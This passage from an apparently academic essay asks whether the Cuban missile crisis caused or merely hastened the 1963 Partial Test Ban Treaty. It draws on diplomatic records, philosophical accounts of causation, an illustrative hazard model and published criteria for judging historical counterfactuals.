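A month later the two sides were slightly closer. Khrushchev (1962) wrote to Kennedy on 28 September that the powers could sign a treaty covering the three environments and keep negotiating about underground tests, provided that all nuclear powers refrained from such tests until they agreed. Kennedy, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, described the Soviet proposal as a five-year moratorium. An online chronology, JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis September 1962*, reports that Khrushchev accepted the Western partial ban on 4 September. His letter shows that he was still attaching the condition the Western powers had refused, at least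 at the end of the month.

Khrushchev had already decided to put missiles in Cuba when he wrote the September letter, so it is imperfect evidence of what Soviet policy would have been without them. He discussed both Cuba and Berlin in the letter, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. In April, officials in Washington had suspected that the Soviets were "marking time" in the test ban talks, as if waiting for something to happen. If Khrushchev expected the missiles to strengthen his bargaining position, he may have demanded tougher terms that autumn than he would have accepted.

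### Fallout, protest and the non-aligned states

Of the pressures that predated the missile crisis, alarm about fallout best explains why a partial ban was worth having. After the Castle Bravo test of 1954, a classified American study found that one such explosion could contaminate about 5,000 square miles at levels hazardous to human life. The Atomic Energy Commission publicly denied that atmospheric testing harmed anyone's health, while its own studies raised questions about strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, in the food supply. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1952 and 1956, took up the cause of a test ban.

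Protest influenced American leaders mainly by damaging the country's reputation. In May 1954 Eisenhower complained to his National Security Council, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." Four years later Dulles warned that refusing all arms control could cost the United States allies as important as Japan, Germany and Britain. Kennedy had similar worries when he approved atmospheric tests in April 1962. He wanted a test planned for Nevada moved to the end of the series because people might photograph its mushroom cloud.

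Western negotiators used this alarm to argue for the draft partial ban. Dean gave the rise in fallout as one of his three reasons for a partial ban, and Godber told Kuznetsov that atmospheric tests worried people most.

But public opinion had delayed tests without stopping them. The Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb on 30 October 1961, despite an appeal from the UN General Assembly that month not to. Kennedy resumed atmospheric tests six months later, although he had every reason to expect bad publicity. Khrushchev did not have to face voters or a free press, so protest mattered to him chiefly because it affected foreign relations.

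The non-aligned states, which belonged to neither Cold War alliance, could reach him that way. In September 1961, according to another chronology held by ICAAD, Nehru and President Nkrumah of Ghana delivered a message to Khrushchev, while the presidents of Mali and Indonesia took one to Kennedy. In April 1962, according to a United Nations report from that spring, eight states on the Geneva committee, including Brazil, India and Mexico, submitted a joint memorandum on ending tests. They suggested an international commission of scientists to investigate suspicious events.

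These efforts kept the negotiations going, but the eight states were trying to end all tests, not to reach a partial ban like the 1963 treaty. Kuznetsov cited their memorandum as a better basis for agreement when he turned down the partial draft. Later in 1962 the General Assembly recommended a three-environment ban with an interim halt to underground tests. The Soviet bloc voted against that paragraph of the resolution, according to another Office of the Historian note, even though it resembled Khrushchev's own proposal. The bloc may have objected to the paragraph's call for an international commission to detect and identify seismic events.

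### Testing underground and listening from a distance

Western governments had good reason to think they could check a partial ban from outside the Soviet Union. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, American acoustic sensors picked up the explosion almost at once, and analysts soon estimated its yield at about 150 kilotons. In July 1962 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, advised Kennedy that an atmospheric ban would let the United States test underground without worrying about Soviet cheating.

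In 1958 even Edward Teller, the physicist who became the best-known opponent of a test ban, sought an exemption for underground tests. In October 1961 the American weapons laboratories planned to continue underground testing, despite its higher cost, partly to improve their techniques in case atmospheric tests were banned.

The option of testing underground made a partial ban tolerable to Washington in 1962, but American confidence in underground testing had limits. At a meeting recorded in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, Dean asked what would happen to weapons development if the United States renewed the 1961 offer. Seaborg answered that testing effectively and quickly enough underground would be hard. The first American underground test after the moratorium supports his view. Kennedy had wanted it to be bigger than the first Soviet explosion,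 but it yielded only 2.6 kilotons.

The same option made the ban unattractive to Moscow. In September 1961 a Soviet diplomat told an American colleague that his country had conducted 70 tests and the United States over a hundred. The actual American total was closer to 200. A government that believed it was behind had reason to distrust a treaty that still allowed the kind of testing its rival had been preparing for.

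However, that Soviet disadvantage may have been shrinking. In August 1962, with another Soviet series under way, Kuznetsov drew attention to a suggestion that all tests should end at the beginning of 1963. Dean said that any cut-off date should take account of each side's present security concerns. Both men seem to have wanted their own country's tests finished before a ban began. A ban on atmospheric testing plausibly disadvantaged the Soviet Union less after its biggest series than before it, for reasons unrelated to the missile crisis. Direct evidence that Khrushchev reasoned this way would make this argument much stronger.

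### New nuclear powers and the Chinese quarrel

Both superpowers expected a test ban to make it harder for other countries to build the bomb. In March 1958 State Department analysts judged that the Soviet leaders probably saw a ban as a way to hold back further nuclear powers without giving up much themselves. In August 1962 the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, told the Soviet ambassador that both countries would be better off if no others developed nuclear weapons, even if they disagreed about which would be the most dangerous. Washington worried most about China, and Moscow about West Germany.

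Moscow's fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany extended to an American plan for a multilateral force, a fleet with nuclear weapons in which West European allies would take part. Washington meant the plan to keep West Germany from wanting its own bomb, but Moscow saw it as a step towards one. *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente* (Wenger and Suri, 2000) attributes Khrushchev's threats over Berlin and Cuba to this fear and to American nuclear superiority. If this is right, the fear that gave Khrushchev a reason to sign a test ban also helped cause the crises that interrupted the talks.

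It was doubtful that a partial ban would stop proliferation. Dean argued that it would discourage new nuclear powers because none of the existing ones had made its first test underground, but Macmillan had warned in 1959 that allowing any tests would leave other countries a way to become nuclear powers. In October 1962 a senior CIA official, Ray Cline, expected China to go ahead with its nuclear programme whatever Moscow wanted. The hope of stopping proliferation gave leaders a reason to want some kind of test ban, but it was a stronger reason for a comprehensive ban than for a partial one.

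The split between the Soviet Union and China could explain why Khrushchev became willing to accept less. As long as he valued the alliance, he had to consider Chinese anger at a treaty that would brand China an outlaw for testing. Once the alliance was failing, China's anger mattered less to him, and isolating China might even have appealed to him. An early version of this idea appears in the 1958 State Department analysis, which suggested that a ban would help Moscow resist Chinese requests for nuclear weapons.

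But most of the evidence that the split affected Khrushchev's decision comes from 1963, and much of it is American opinion about his motives. There is evidence of a motive from before the crisis, but little sign that it was changing Soviet policy on underground tests. The split still deserves attention because, unlike the alarm about fallout, it was growing rapidly in the months when the Soviet position changed.

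### What still had to change

By the end of September 1962 the Western powers had offered a treaty close to the one they later signed, and Khrushchev had said he would sign one like it if underground testing stopped as well. The offer already covered the same three environments and did without inspectors, so an explanation of the 1963 treaty mainly has to account for why Khrushchev dropped his demand for a moratorium on underground tests.

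The popular argument that the crisis led to the test ban must explain why the fear of October 1962 would have made Khrushchev readier to let the Americans test underground. Showing that the crisis made both leaders more anxious about nuclear war isn't enough. His government's stated objection to underground tests was that they would speed up the arms race, so a more anxious Khrushchev might have insisted even more strongly on the moratorium.

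But the American position may not have been fixed. Dean could promise in August 1962 to sign a partial treaty because nobody had accepted it. If it had been accepted, Kennedy would have needed the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Conservative Republicans in the Senate had demanded an ironclad verification system. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed ending atmospheric tests, and their testimony against the treaty could have defeated it. Kennedy also had to reassure allies. Wenger and Suri describe the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, demanding unquestioned Western nuclear superiority.

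On this view, the crisis helped by strengthening Kennedy's position at home. Because he had just made Khrushchev remove missiles from Cuba, he was harder to accuse of weakness and could accept a compromise that would have been risky a year before. This is the best argument that the crisis was a cause on the American side, and it doesn't depend on Khrushchev's motives.

The record only partly supports this claim. The Chiefs were still asking for tests "in all environments" in April 1963, so the crisis had not changed their minds. The promises that later won their consent would also have been available in 1962, since the partial draft allowed underground tests and left each country to do its own monitoring. The draft also avoided the critics' strongest argument, which was about inspectors. But an article published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports that 34 senators proposed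 a resolution in favour of a partial ban at the end of May 1963, which suggests support in the Senate that Kennedy may not have had the previous summer. The Senate eventually approved the treaty with fourteen votes more than it needed, so a treaty could have passed in 1962 with somewhat less support.

It is uncertain whether Kennedy could have won the Senate vote in 1962, and this matters for judging how close a treaty was. But the Senate's position was not tested that year because Khrushchev did not agree to a treaty that Kennedy could submit.

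### Why the earlier failures matter

The strongest evidence that there would have been no treaty without the crisis is that all these pressures had existed for years without producing one. They cannot by themselves explain why a treaty was signed in 1963.

In the earlier three-pressure model, this rules out any one pressure being enough. It also counts against protest and Soviet interest being enough together, if Khrushchev's letter of September 1962 already shows Soviet interest. Someone who believes those two were enough has to argue that Soviet interest was still too weak that autumn and would have grown without the crisis.

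Soviet terms softened from a flat refusal in September 1961 to an indefinite moratorium that November and a five-year one by the autumn of 1962. The shift was uneven, and Kuznetsov's speech in August 1962 gave little sign that the Soviet position was softening. A negotiator could reasonably have read the changes as progress or as the same Soviet demand reworded.

The Western position had also moved, but in the other direction. By 1962 Dean would not consider even the kind of short moratorium that Eisenhower had accepted two years before. The talks were therefore deadlocked in 1962 partly because the West had withdrawn a concession, and a treaty with a short moratorium could also have ended the deadlock. Such a treaty would have differed from the Partial Test Ban Treaty as signed, but it would have stopped the same tests in the atmosphere.

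## Causing a treaty and bringing its date forward

If the three governments would have signed much the same text by 1965 anyway, the missile crisis was an accelerant, meaning that it brought the treaty forward. Signing two years earlier still had some value, because each further year of atmospheric testing on the scale of 1962 would have spread more fallout. But people who cite the test ban as a precedent usually mean that without the crisis there would have been no treaty. An accelerant makes that difference only if the opportunity for a treaty would have disappeared in the meantime.

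### Would a 1965 ban have been the same treaty?

The but-for test requires us to decide what counts as "the treaty". In *Postscripts to "Causation"*, Lewis calls an event fragile to the extent that it could not have happened at a different time or in a different manner. If a singer has laryngitis, we can say that the organisers should have postponed the performance, or that they should have cancelled it and scheduled another. Lewis thinks these mean the same thing, and that there is no right answer about how fragile the performance is.

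If any change of date makes a different treaty, the crisis was a but-for cause even if it moved the signing by only a week. But so was everything else that affected the date, and even a slow translator at the Moscow talks would count as a cause of the test ban. Lewis imagines a man who eats a big dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. The dinner slows the poison and slightly changes the time of death, but nobody would ordinarily say that the dinner killed him.

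McDonnell (2019), in *The Non-Occurrence of Events*, proposes limiting this by removing the cause completely and asking whether the effect loses at least one feature that matters in the context. When a ball breaks a bottle, the breaking matters and the colour of the glass usually does not. On this view, whether a 1965 ban is the same event depends on why someone is asking. A biographer of Kennedy would consider a treaty signed by another president a different treaty. Someone who wants to know whether rival states will accept binding limits would consider the same obligations two years later the same outcome, and the popular argument is about that outcome.

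### Hastening and delaying

Ordinary speech treats hastening an event differently from delaying it. Jonathan Bennett (1987), in *Event-causation*, describes a forest that heavy April rain saves from burning in May, but that lightning sets alight in June. Without the rain, the forest would already have burned and the June fire would not have happened, yet it is absurd to say that the rain caused the fire. By contrast, people readily call lightning the cause of a fire without asking whether the forest would have burned later anyway.

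The U-2 affair may be a case like the April rain. If the Paris summit of 1960 would otherwise have produced an agreement, the affair delayed a test ban by three years, yet people don't usually list it among the causes of the 1963 treaty. By contrast, most people would call the missile crisis a cause if it brought the treaty forward by two years.

Bennett suggests that the word "cause" covers hastening, since to cause a fire is to make something burn at a certain time "rather than later or never". If he is right, "the crisis caused the treaty" is true whether the alternative was a treaty in 1965 or no treaty at all. Someone can therefore show that the crisis brought the treaty forward and then, without noticing, argue as if there would never have been a treaty without it.

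Bennett was arguing against the but-for analysis of causation. His example is a pebble that someone kicks off a wall a few seconds before a wrecking ball would have knocked it down, but the argument works equally well for a treaty. In one possible history, Khrushchev sends the missiles and the treaty comes in 1963. In another, he keeps them at home and it comes in 1965. In the first history, sending the missiles hastened the treaty and so was a cause of it. The but-for analysis then implies that the 1963 treaty would not have occurred without the missiles, so the 1965 treaty must be a different event. In the second history, keeping the missiles at home only delayed the treaty and so did not cause it. The analysis then implies that the 1965 treaty would have occurred even if he had sent them, so the 1963 treaty must be the same event. These two results contradict each other, and Bennett concludes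 that no version of the analysis fits the way people ordinarily think about causes.

The philosopher L. A. Paul replied in 1998 with an amendment, which Lewis quotes in *Causation as Influence*. An event depends on a cause if, without the cause, it would not have occurred at all or would have occurred later. This definition applies whether or not the later treaty is the same event. Paul and Lewis both preferred to count delayers as causes too, so that any difference in timing is enough. Bennett had by then given up the asymmetry between hasteners and delayers.

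If delayers are causes, we need to explain why people resist calling them that. Lewis, citing the philosopher Penelope Mackie, suggests that a delayer often prevents an earlier version of the event. Asked whether it prevented the event or caused it, people answer "prevented" and overlook that it might have done both. Mackie also appealed to prevention to explain the resistance, and she was inclined to think that delayers are causes, though it is usually odd to call them that.

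On Lewis's final view, then, the U-2 affair was a cause of the 1963 treaty. Historians can accept this without much trouble if they also say whether the treaty's existence depended on the affair or only its timing did. Lewis distinguishes these two kinds of dependence, and philosophers disagree about whether both should be called causation. The popular argument needs the first kind, whatever we call the second.

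Some events that hasten an outcome barely seem to cause it. If a signalman switches a train to a slightly shorter track, it arrives a few minutes early, but it would be strange to say that he caused its arrival, because the train was going to arrive anyway. A treaty that three governments have failed to agree on for four years is much less certain, and a delay could prevent it altogether.

### Policy windows

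The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of why delay can cause a proposal to fail. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based largely on interviews about health and transport policy in Washington, he argued that governments act when officials see a problem as pressing, a workable solution is ready, and the politics are favourable, all at the same time. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. Windows close when an election or a change of personnel alters the politics, when attention moves elsewhere, or when people believe they have dealt with the problem. Advocates who miss one may have to wait a long time for the next.

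Fallout and the spread of nuclear weapons were recognised problems well before 1962, and the Western partial draft offered a solution, but favourable politics were missing. In Kingdon's terms, the crisis would have mattered mainly by changing the politics, since it added no new evidence about fallout. A crisis over missiles in Cuba could then lead to a treaty on nuclear testing because a draft already existed.

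Kingdon was writing about a single government, but a treaty needs a window to be open in several capitals at once. If, for illustration, the politics were favourable a third of the time in Washington and, independently, a third of the time in Moscow, both windows would be open together only a ninth of the time. A shock that affects both capitals can make their windows coincide, and that may be its main contribution, even if it makes neither government much keener on a treaty in the long run. It could also close both windows together, as the U-2 affair did.

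### When a delay becomes a failure

A simple hazard model shows how much the crisis's effect depends on how long the opportunity for agreement lasts. In such a model, an event that has not yet happened has some chance of happening in each period. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of agreement is 0.3 without the crisis and 0.7 with it.

The chance of no treaty after several years is the yearly chance of failure raised to the power of the number of years. Over two years without the crisis, it is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, so the chance of a treaty is 0.51. With the crisis, it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, so the chance of a treaty is 0.91. Over ten years, the chance of a treaty is 0.97 without the crisis and nearly 1 with it. If the opportunity lasts indefinitely, there will almost certainly be a treaty either way, and the crisis only shortens the average wait from about 3.3 years to about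 1.4.

So the crisis adds forty percentage points to the chance of a treaty within two years, but less than three points to the chance of one within ten. The two-year figure is the relevant one if the opportunity was going to end in the autumn of 1964.

We can replace the fixed deadline with some chance, after each year without agreement, that the opportunity closes for good. The chance that a treaty is ever signed is then as follows.

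| Yearly chance that the opportunity closes | Treaty ever, without the crisis | Treaty ever, with the crisis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

In the first row, the crisis only makes treaties happen sooner. In every other row, some of the treaties it brings forward would never have been signed without it.

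Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful. It keeps the effect of the crisis constant, although fear probably fades. If the chance is 0.7 in the first year and then falls back to 0.3, the crisis raises the two-year chance only from 0.51 to 0.79. The chance without the crisis may also have been well below 0.3. At 0.1 a year, the chance of a treaty within ten years is only 0.65, so even a long-lasting opportunity could easily pass without a treaty. The record before the crisis somewhat supports the lower figure. Four years without agreement are nearly three times as probable at 0.1 a year as at 0.3, though they would not be very surprising at 0.3.

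On the other hand, the yearly chance of a treaty could have risen without any crisis. If atmospheric tests had continued, the fallout and protests would have continued too.

Using probabilities also changes what it means to call the crisis a cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis counts an event as depending on a cause if the event's chance would have been much lower without that cause. In *Postscripts to "Causation"* he explains that "much lower" means lower by a large factor, such as a fall from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. In our illustration, the crisis raises the chance of a treaty within two years by a factor of only 1.8, so it isn't clearly a cause by this standard, and over ten years it plainly isn't one.

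If a treaty had a 0.51 chance without the crisis, it may not follow that there is a 0.49 probability that the crisis was a but-for cause. Lewis rejects a similar inference because it assumes a hidden fact about whether the event would have happened anyway. He thinks there may be no such fact when an outcome is a matter of chance. If he is right, the archives could at best show how likely a treaty by 1965 was without the crisis, not whether there would have been one.

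### What could have closed the opportunity

None of the three leaders who agreed the treaty was still in office fifteen months after its signing, so a treaty delayed by that long would have needed agreement from their successors. Macmillan resigned in October 1963, a little over two months after the signing. An assassin killed Kennedy on 22 November, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him on 14 October 1964.

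Kennedy's death might have ended the chance of a treaty because so much of the negotiation went through his private correspondence with Khrushchev. His successor, Lyndon Johnson, had to win an election within a year. Johnson's Republican opponent, Barry Goldwater, who voted against the actual treaty in the Senate, could have made an unsigned one a campaign issue. Johnson might well have put the treaty off until 1965.

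But Johnson presented himself as the man who would finish Kennedy's work, and he kept Rusk, McNamara and Seaborg in their posts. In April 1964 he and Khrushchev announced parallel cuts in the production of material for nuclear weapons. The announcements show that Khrushchev kept dealing with Washington after the change of president, even in an election year. They don't prove that Johnson would have signed a test ban of his own, because they were only unilateral statements and the treaty had already improved relations. Johnson won the 1964 election by a landslide and had a large Democratic majority in the Senate. A president who wanted a treaty would have found it easier to get one approved in early 1965 than in 1963.

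Khrushchev's fall looks more dangerous. He had made the decisive concession, and in a dictatorship a new leadership can abandon a policy overnight. His successors, Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, tried at first to mend relations with China, which detested the test ban. They also oversaw a large build-up of nuclear missiles. If they had inherited a Soviet demand for a moratorium on underground tests, they would have had little reason to drop it when they took power.

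However, the attempt at reconciliation with China soon failed, and Andrei Gromyko, who had signed the treaty as foreign minister, stayed in his post. The new leaders kept to the ban, though keeping a treaty is easier than making one. Khrushchev's colleagues also held his handling of Cuba against him, among many other complaints, so without the missile crisis he might have stayed in power longer, which would have prolonged the opportunity for a treaty.

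China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964, two days after Khrushchev's removal. If there had still been no test ban, the explosion would probably have weakened one argument for a partial ban, that it could stop China from getting the bomb, and strengthened the case for some joint action against the spread of nuclear weapons. American opponents could have argued that the United States should not restrict its own testing while a hostile new nuclear power tested in the atmosphere, and the military could have asked for atmospheric tests to develop defences against Chinese missiles. But both superpowers also now had a vivid example of the danger they had been warning about. In January 1965, a committee appointed by Johnson and chaired by Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, recommended a much stronger effort against proliferation. Neither superpower used the Chinese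 test as grounds for leaving the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

The escalation in Vietnam went on for years, unlike a single test or a change of leader. In February 1965 American aircraft bombed North Vietnam while Kosygin was visiting its capital. The Soviet Union could hardly rush to sign a treaty with a country that was bombing its ally, especially when China was accusing the Soviets of colluding with the Americans. If the test ban had still been unsigned that spring, it could plausibly have been postponed for a long time.

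Yet the two governments reached agreements during the war. In January 1967 they signed a treaty banning nuclear weapons from orbit. On 1 July 1968, with about half a million American troops in Vietnam, they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The first American and Soviet drafts of that treaty dated from 1965, after all three leaders who made the test ban had left office. The main obstacle in the negotiations was the old argument over West German access to nuclear weapons, not Vietnam. The US Senate put off its vote when the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, but approved the treaty the following March under a new president, Richard Nixon.

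The Non-Proliferation Treaty is good evidence that changes of leader and a regional war did not make superpower agreements impossible. It is weaker evidence about whether a test ban would have come without the missile crisis, because it mainly restrained other countries, whereas a test ban restricted the superpowers themselves. It was also negotiated after the crisis and the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and Finke attributes it partly to the fears of October 1962. If the crisis made both treaties possible, the later one cannot show that the test ban would have come without the crisis. A defender of the view that the crisis only accelerated the test ban can answer that China's bomb and the fear of a West German one gave both governments sufficient reason to act in 1968.

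The comprehensive ban is a more discouraging precedent. After the near-agreement of 1960 lapsed, no comprehensive ban was ready to sign until 1996, and that treaty has still not entered into force. The partial treaty was one reason for the long wait, because it removed most of the fallout and, with it, much of the public pressure for anything more. Kingdon describes this as one of the ways policy windows close. Without a partial treaty, that pressure would have persisted through 1964 and 1965.

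None of these events alone seems likely to have permanently ended the chance of a partial ban. The worst period would have begun in October 1964, when the Soviet leadership changed and China tested its first bomb in the same week. The United States began bombing North Vietnam four months later. If no agreement had been reached before October 1964, one could plausibly have been delayed until 1967 or 1968. If we guess that the chance of permanently losing the opportunity was between 0.1 and 0.2 per year, then in the illustrative model the crisis adds 15 to 24 percentage points to the chance that a treaty is ever signed. Most of its effect would then have been to bring the date forward.

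## Criteria for a sound historical counterfactual

Any estimate of how long a test ban would have stayed possible after 1963 is a counterfactual. Many historians distrust counterfactuals on principle, but political scientists and psychologists have proposed rules for telling better ones from worse ones.

### Why a claim about one event needs a counterfactual

The sociologist Max Weber argued in 1905 that historians rely on counterfactuals whether or not they admit it. One of his examples was the battle of Marathon, where the Athenians defeated a Persian army in 490 BC. Historians considered the battle important for later Greek culture, and Weber pointed out that this makes sense only if that culture would have developed differently after a Persian victory.

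Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that when nobody can run an experiment, there are only two ways to test whether C caused E. We can look for other real cases that resemble this one but lack C, or we can imagine this case without C and ask whether E would still have happened. He bases this on the statistical idea of "degrees of freedom", which is the number of cases minus the number of proposed causes minus one. With one case and one cause, the result is minus one, so the case alone cannot support any causal conclusion, and the analyst has to add real or imagined cases.

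Fearon illustrates the choice with the theory that a "cult of the offensive" helped cause the First World War, because European leaders believed that whoever attacked first would gain an enormous advantage. A researcher could collect many international disputes and check whether leaders with this belief went to war more often. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera instead worked out how rational leaders in 1914 would have acted if they had known how strong defenders really were. He thought they would have felt less pressure to mobilise first and had more time to correct mistakes, so the quarrel between Austria and Serbia would probably have stayed small. Because Van Evera had written out this scenario, another political scientist, Scott Sagan, could object that purely defensive armies could not have made credible threats on behalf of their allies, which might have made smaller wars more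 likely.

Van Evera's argument relies on facts about 1914 and on general principles that were plausible before he applied them to that case. Unlike a statistical estimate, it has no margin of error. Ranking causes is harder still, because showing that the missile crisis mattered more than alarm about fallout would require two imagined histories, one with the crisis but no alarm and another with the alarm but no crisis.

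Lebow (2009) says in *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction* that anyone who claims x caused y assumes that, other things being equal, y would not have happened without x. This assumption is too strong when an outcome had several sufficient causes, but even a historian who says only that the crisis contributed to the treaty needs to say in what circumstances it would have made a difference.

### The historians' objections

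Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's rule that "a historian should never deal in speculations about what did not happen". E. H. Carr called the might-have-beens of history a parlour game, and E. P. Thompson dismissed them in coarser language. Richard Evans made a more detailed case against counterfactuals in *Altered Pasts*. He accepts that historians can consider the choices open to people at the time, but objects to long chains of speculation, and he thinks many writers pick a turning point that leads to the past they would have preferred.

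Taylor's rule is very hard to follow. In *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, Lebow (2000) points out that Carr himself wrote that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that socialism would have developed differently without him. Similarly, Britain and France did fail to appease Hitler, but the usual lesson, that they could have deterred him by threatening war, is a counterfactual. The question is not idle speculation, because historians have used German documents to look for the point after which nobody could have deterred him.

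Refusing to consider alternatives also encourages the belief that whatever happened had to happen. Richard Herrmann and Lebow interviewed American, Soviet and European officials who had taken part in ending the Cold War. Almost all thought it had to end when and how it did. But they also insisted that the agreements they had worked on could easily have failed, and struggled to reconcile the two beliefs.

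Evans's complaints are harder to dismiss, because an author with a preferred conclusion can usually find a turning point that leads to it. Readers need some way to notice when an author has done this.

### Tetlock and Belkin's six criteria

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed the six best-known criteria in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). The philosopher Virmajoki comments on each in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020).

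Clarity means stating the antecedent and the consequent precisely, and changing one cause at a time. "Without Gorbachev, the Cold War would have continued" is too vague. Grishin, Romanov or Ligachev might have become Soviet leader in 1985 instead, each with his own record and commitments, and "continued" could mean until 1995 or until today. The way an author removes a cause can also affect the answer. Virmajoki asks what he would have had for breakfast if there had been no oatmeal in his kitchen. If his children had finished it, he would have eaten bread, but if he had not gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either. Similarly, a Soviet Union where Gorbachev narrowly lost the leadership is different from one where hardliners had already driven out every reformer.

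Cotenability means that the imagined change is compatible with everything else the counterfactual holds fixed. In the standard example, from economic history, Robert Fogel claimed that the nineteenth-century American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways. He argued in part that inventors would have had a strong incentive to develop the internal combustion engine sooner. Jon Elster replied that a society able to produce cars that early would almost certainly have produced railways too.

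The political scientist John Mueller made a similar mistake about the Cold War. He argued that even without nuclear weapons, memories of the Second World War and general satisfaction with the status quo would have kept the superpowers at peace. He supported this by going through the post-war years as they actually happened, including the missile crisis. But as Lebow says, Khrushchev would have had no good reason to send Cuba missiles with conventional warheads, because they could not have deterred an American invasion and might have provoked one.

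Virmajoki thinks cotenability can be too strict. Suppose a colony of bacteria doubles every hour and should now have 4,000 members. It cannot have 8,000 at that growth rate, yet we can easily work out that 8,000 would have become 16,000 an hour later. So we may impose a change that could not have happened under our theory. This is a good defence of a single change at a single moment, and it resembles Lewis's way of removing an event from history. It doesn't help Fogel much, because his inventors stay inventive for decades and he would have to keep preventing them from building railways.

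The rule of minimal rewriting, which goes back to Max Weber, is to alter as few well-established facts as possible. To test how much Ronald Reagan contributed to the end of the Cold War, Lebow prefers to imagine that the bullet John Hinckley fired into Reagan in 1981 had landed a few millimetres closer to a vital organ, because undoing Reagan's 1980 election victory would require a complicated story about the campaign. A small change leaves people with the goals and circumstances we know about, which makes their behaviour easier to predict. However, a counterfactual that starts from a far-fetched change can still be true. Virmajoki notes that if removing a factor would have changed the outcome, that factor helps explain the outcome, however hard it would have been to remove.

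To be consistent with theory, a counterfactual should connect the change to its supposed result through principles that agree with well-established generalisations. Fearon quotes Kenneth Waltz's claim that the United States and the Soviet Union would have far surpassed other countries in military strength even if nobody had split the atom. This relies on the fairly safe principle that countries with large populations and economies can build large armed forces. By contrast, the claim that the two would have gone to war without nuclear weapons relies on a theory of deterrence, and specialists disagree about deterrence. Tetlock and Belkin worried that each school of thought could produce counterfactuals that support its own views, and experiments on foreign policy experts suggest that they were right. Virmajoki is not worried by this and would map the alternative histories that each theory allows.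 Such a map is useful for planning but does not help much in judging which history was most likely.

A counterfactual should also be consistent with statistical generalisations about how often things happen. For example, the claim that there would have been no Cold War if Russia had become a democracy after 1917 relies on the generalisation that democracies rarely fight one another. Virmajoki reports that critics have questioned the samples, definitions and handling of other causes in the research on this democratic peace. The generalisation also fits the claim badly because it is about wars, and the Cold War was a rivalry whose two main powers never fought a war against each other.

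Projectability requires that the connecting principles hold beyond the cases that suggested them. Virmajoki owns only Adidas shirts, but that doesn't mean a shirt from a Nike shop would have been Adidas. To exclude accidental patterns like this, Tetlock and Belkin want authors to derive testable predictions from their principles and check them against other evidence. During the Cold War, many American officials and scholars believed that the Soviet Union would expand wherever nobody resisted it, and judged "what if" questions accordingly. Others thought its aims were defensive. Lebow reports that Richard Herrmann and Michael Fischerkeller found that neither group had stated its theory in a form that evidence could refute, so counterfactuals based on either theory fail this criterion.

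Virmajoki doubts that such testing can settle much, because a prediction may fail when an additional assumption is wrong and the principle is not, and because historical processes take too long for us to wait for the results. He is right that testing will rarely rule out all theories but one. But an author who cannot name any observation that would count against a principle has given readers little reason to trust it in a counterfactual.

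### Lebow's objections to relying on theory

Anyone who knows the history well can check a counterfactual for clarity, cotenability and minimal rewriting. The other three criteria require established knowledge about how states behave, which Lebow argues does not exist in international relations. After fifty years of intensive research, he says, the field has no accepted laws, and its members do not agree on what "cause" means. Statistical findings are not reliable either. Lebow and Janice Gross Stein examined the data sets used to test deterrence and concluded that ideology had influenced which cases researchers counted as successes for the West.

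Part of the disagreement is about what counterfactuals are for. Lebow separates plausible-world counterfactuals from miracle counterfactuals. In a plausible-world counterfactual, the change must strike readers as realistic for its time and place and have a real chance of leading to the proposed result. For example, Archduke Franz Ferdinand could easily have survived his visit to Sarajevo in 1914, since his assassin got a clear shot only because the procession had taken a wrong turn. A miracle counterfactual need not be possible at all. Tetlock and Belkin give the example that NATO would have stopped the killing of Bosnians sooner if the victims had been dolphins, which is meant to make people ask whether NATO was slow to act because many Bosnians were Muslims. Lebow also counts Mueller's world without nuclear weapons as a miracle, because removing the weapons would mean rewriting a century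 of science and politics.

This distinction leads to Lebow's best argument against theory-based criteria. Most theories of international relations are about large structures, such as the number of great powers or the type of government a state has. To test one of them with a counterfactual, an author has to change a structure, and no small, realistic change will do that. The minimal-rewrite rule therefore conflicts with the demand for theory. The most believable changes are illnesses, accidents and undelivered messages, which no theory of politics covers.

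The last part of the argument proves less than Lebow thinks. We can imagine without a theory that a driver took a different turning, but we need some general principle to conclude that Europe would then have stayed at peace. Tetlock and Belkin's criteria apply to that conclusion. Lebow partly concedes this, because he still wants authors to name the theories and findings their connecting arguments rely on.

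Lebow also rejects a rule that Fearon proposed in a chapter for Tetlock and Belkin's book. This proximity rule, as Lebow describes it, limits us to changes that seem likely to produce the intended result and little else, so causes must be close to their effects in time and, in some sense, in space. Lebow replies that a change large enough to test a theory will almost always have other consequences. He adds an objection from the political scientist Steven Weber, another contributor to the book. We would already have to understand the causes thoroughly to know which changes have only small effects, and then "we would no longer need counterfactuals".

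Applied strictly, the proximity rule would forbid most of the questions that interest historians. It works better as a guide to how confident we should be. We can say more about how Khrushchev would have reacted on 28 October 1962 if Kennedy had refused to promise not to invade Cuba than about how the two men would have negotiated a year later. Fearon also suggested the more modest aim of showing that y would not have happened without x, even if we cannot say what would have happened instead.

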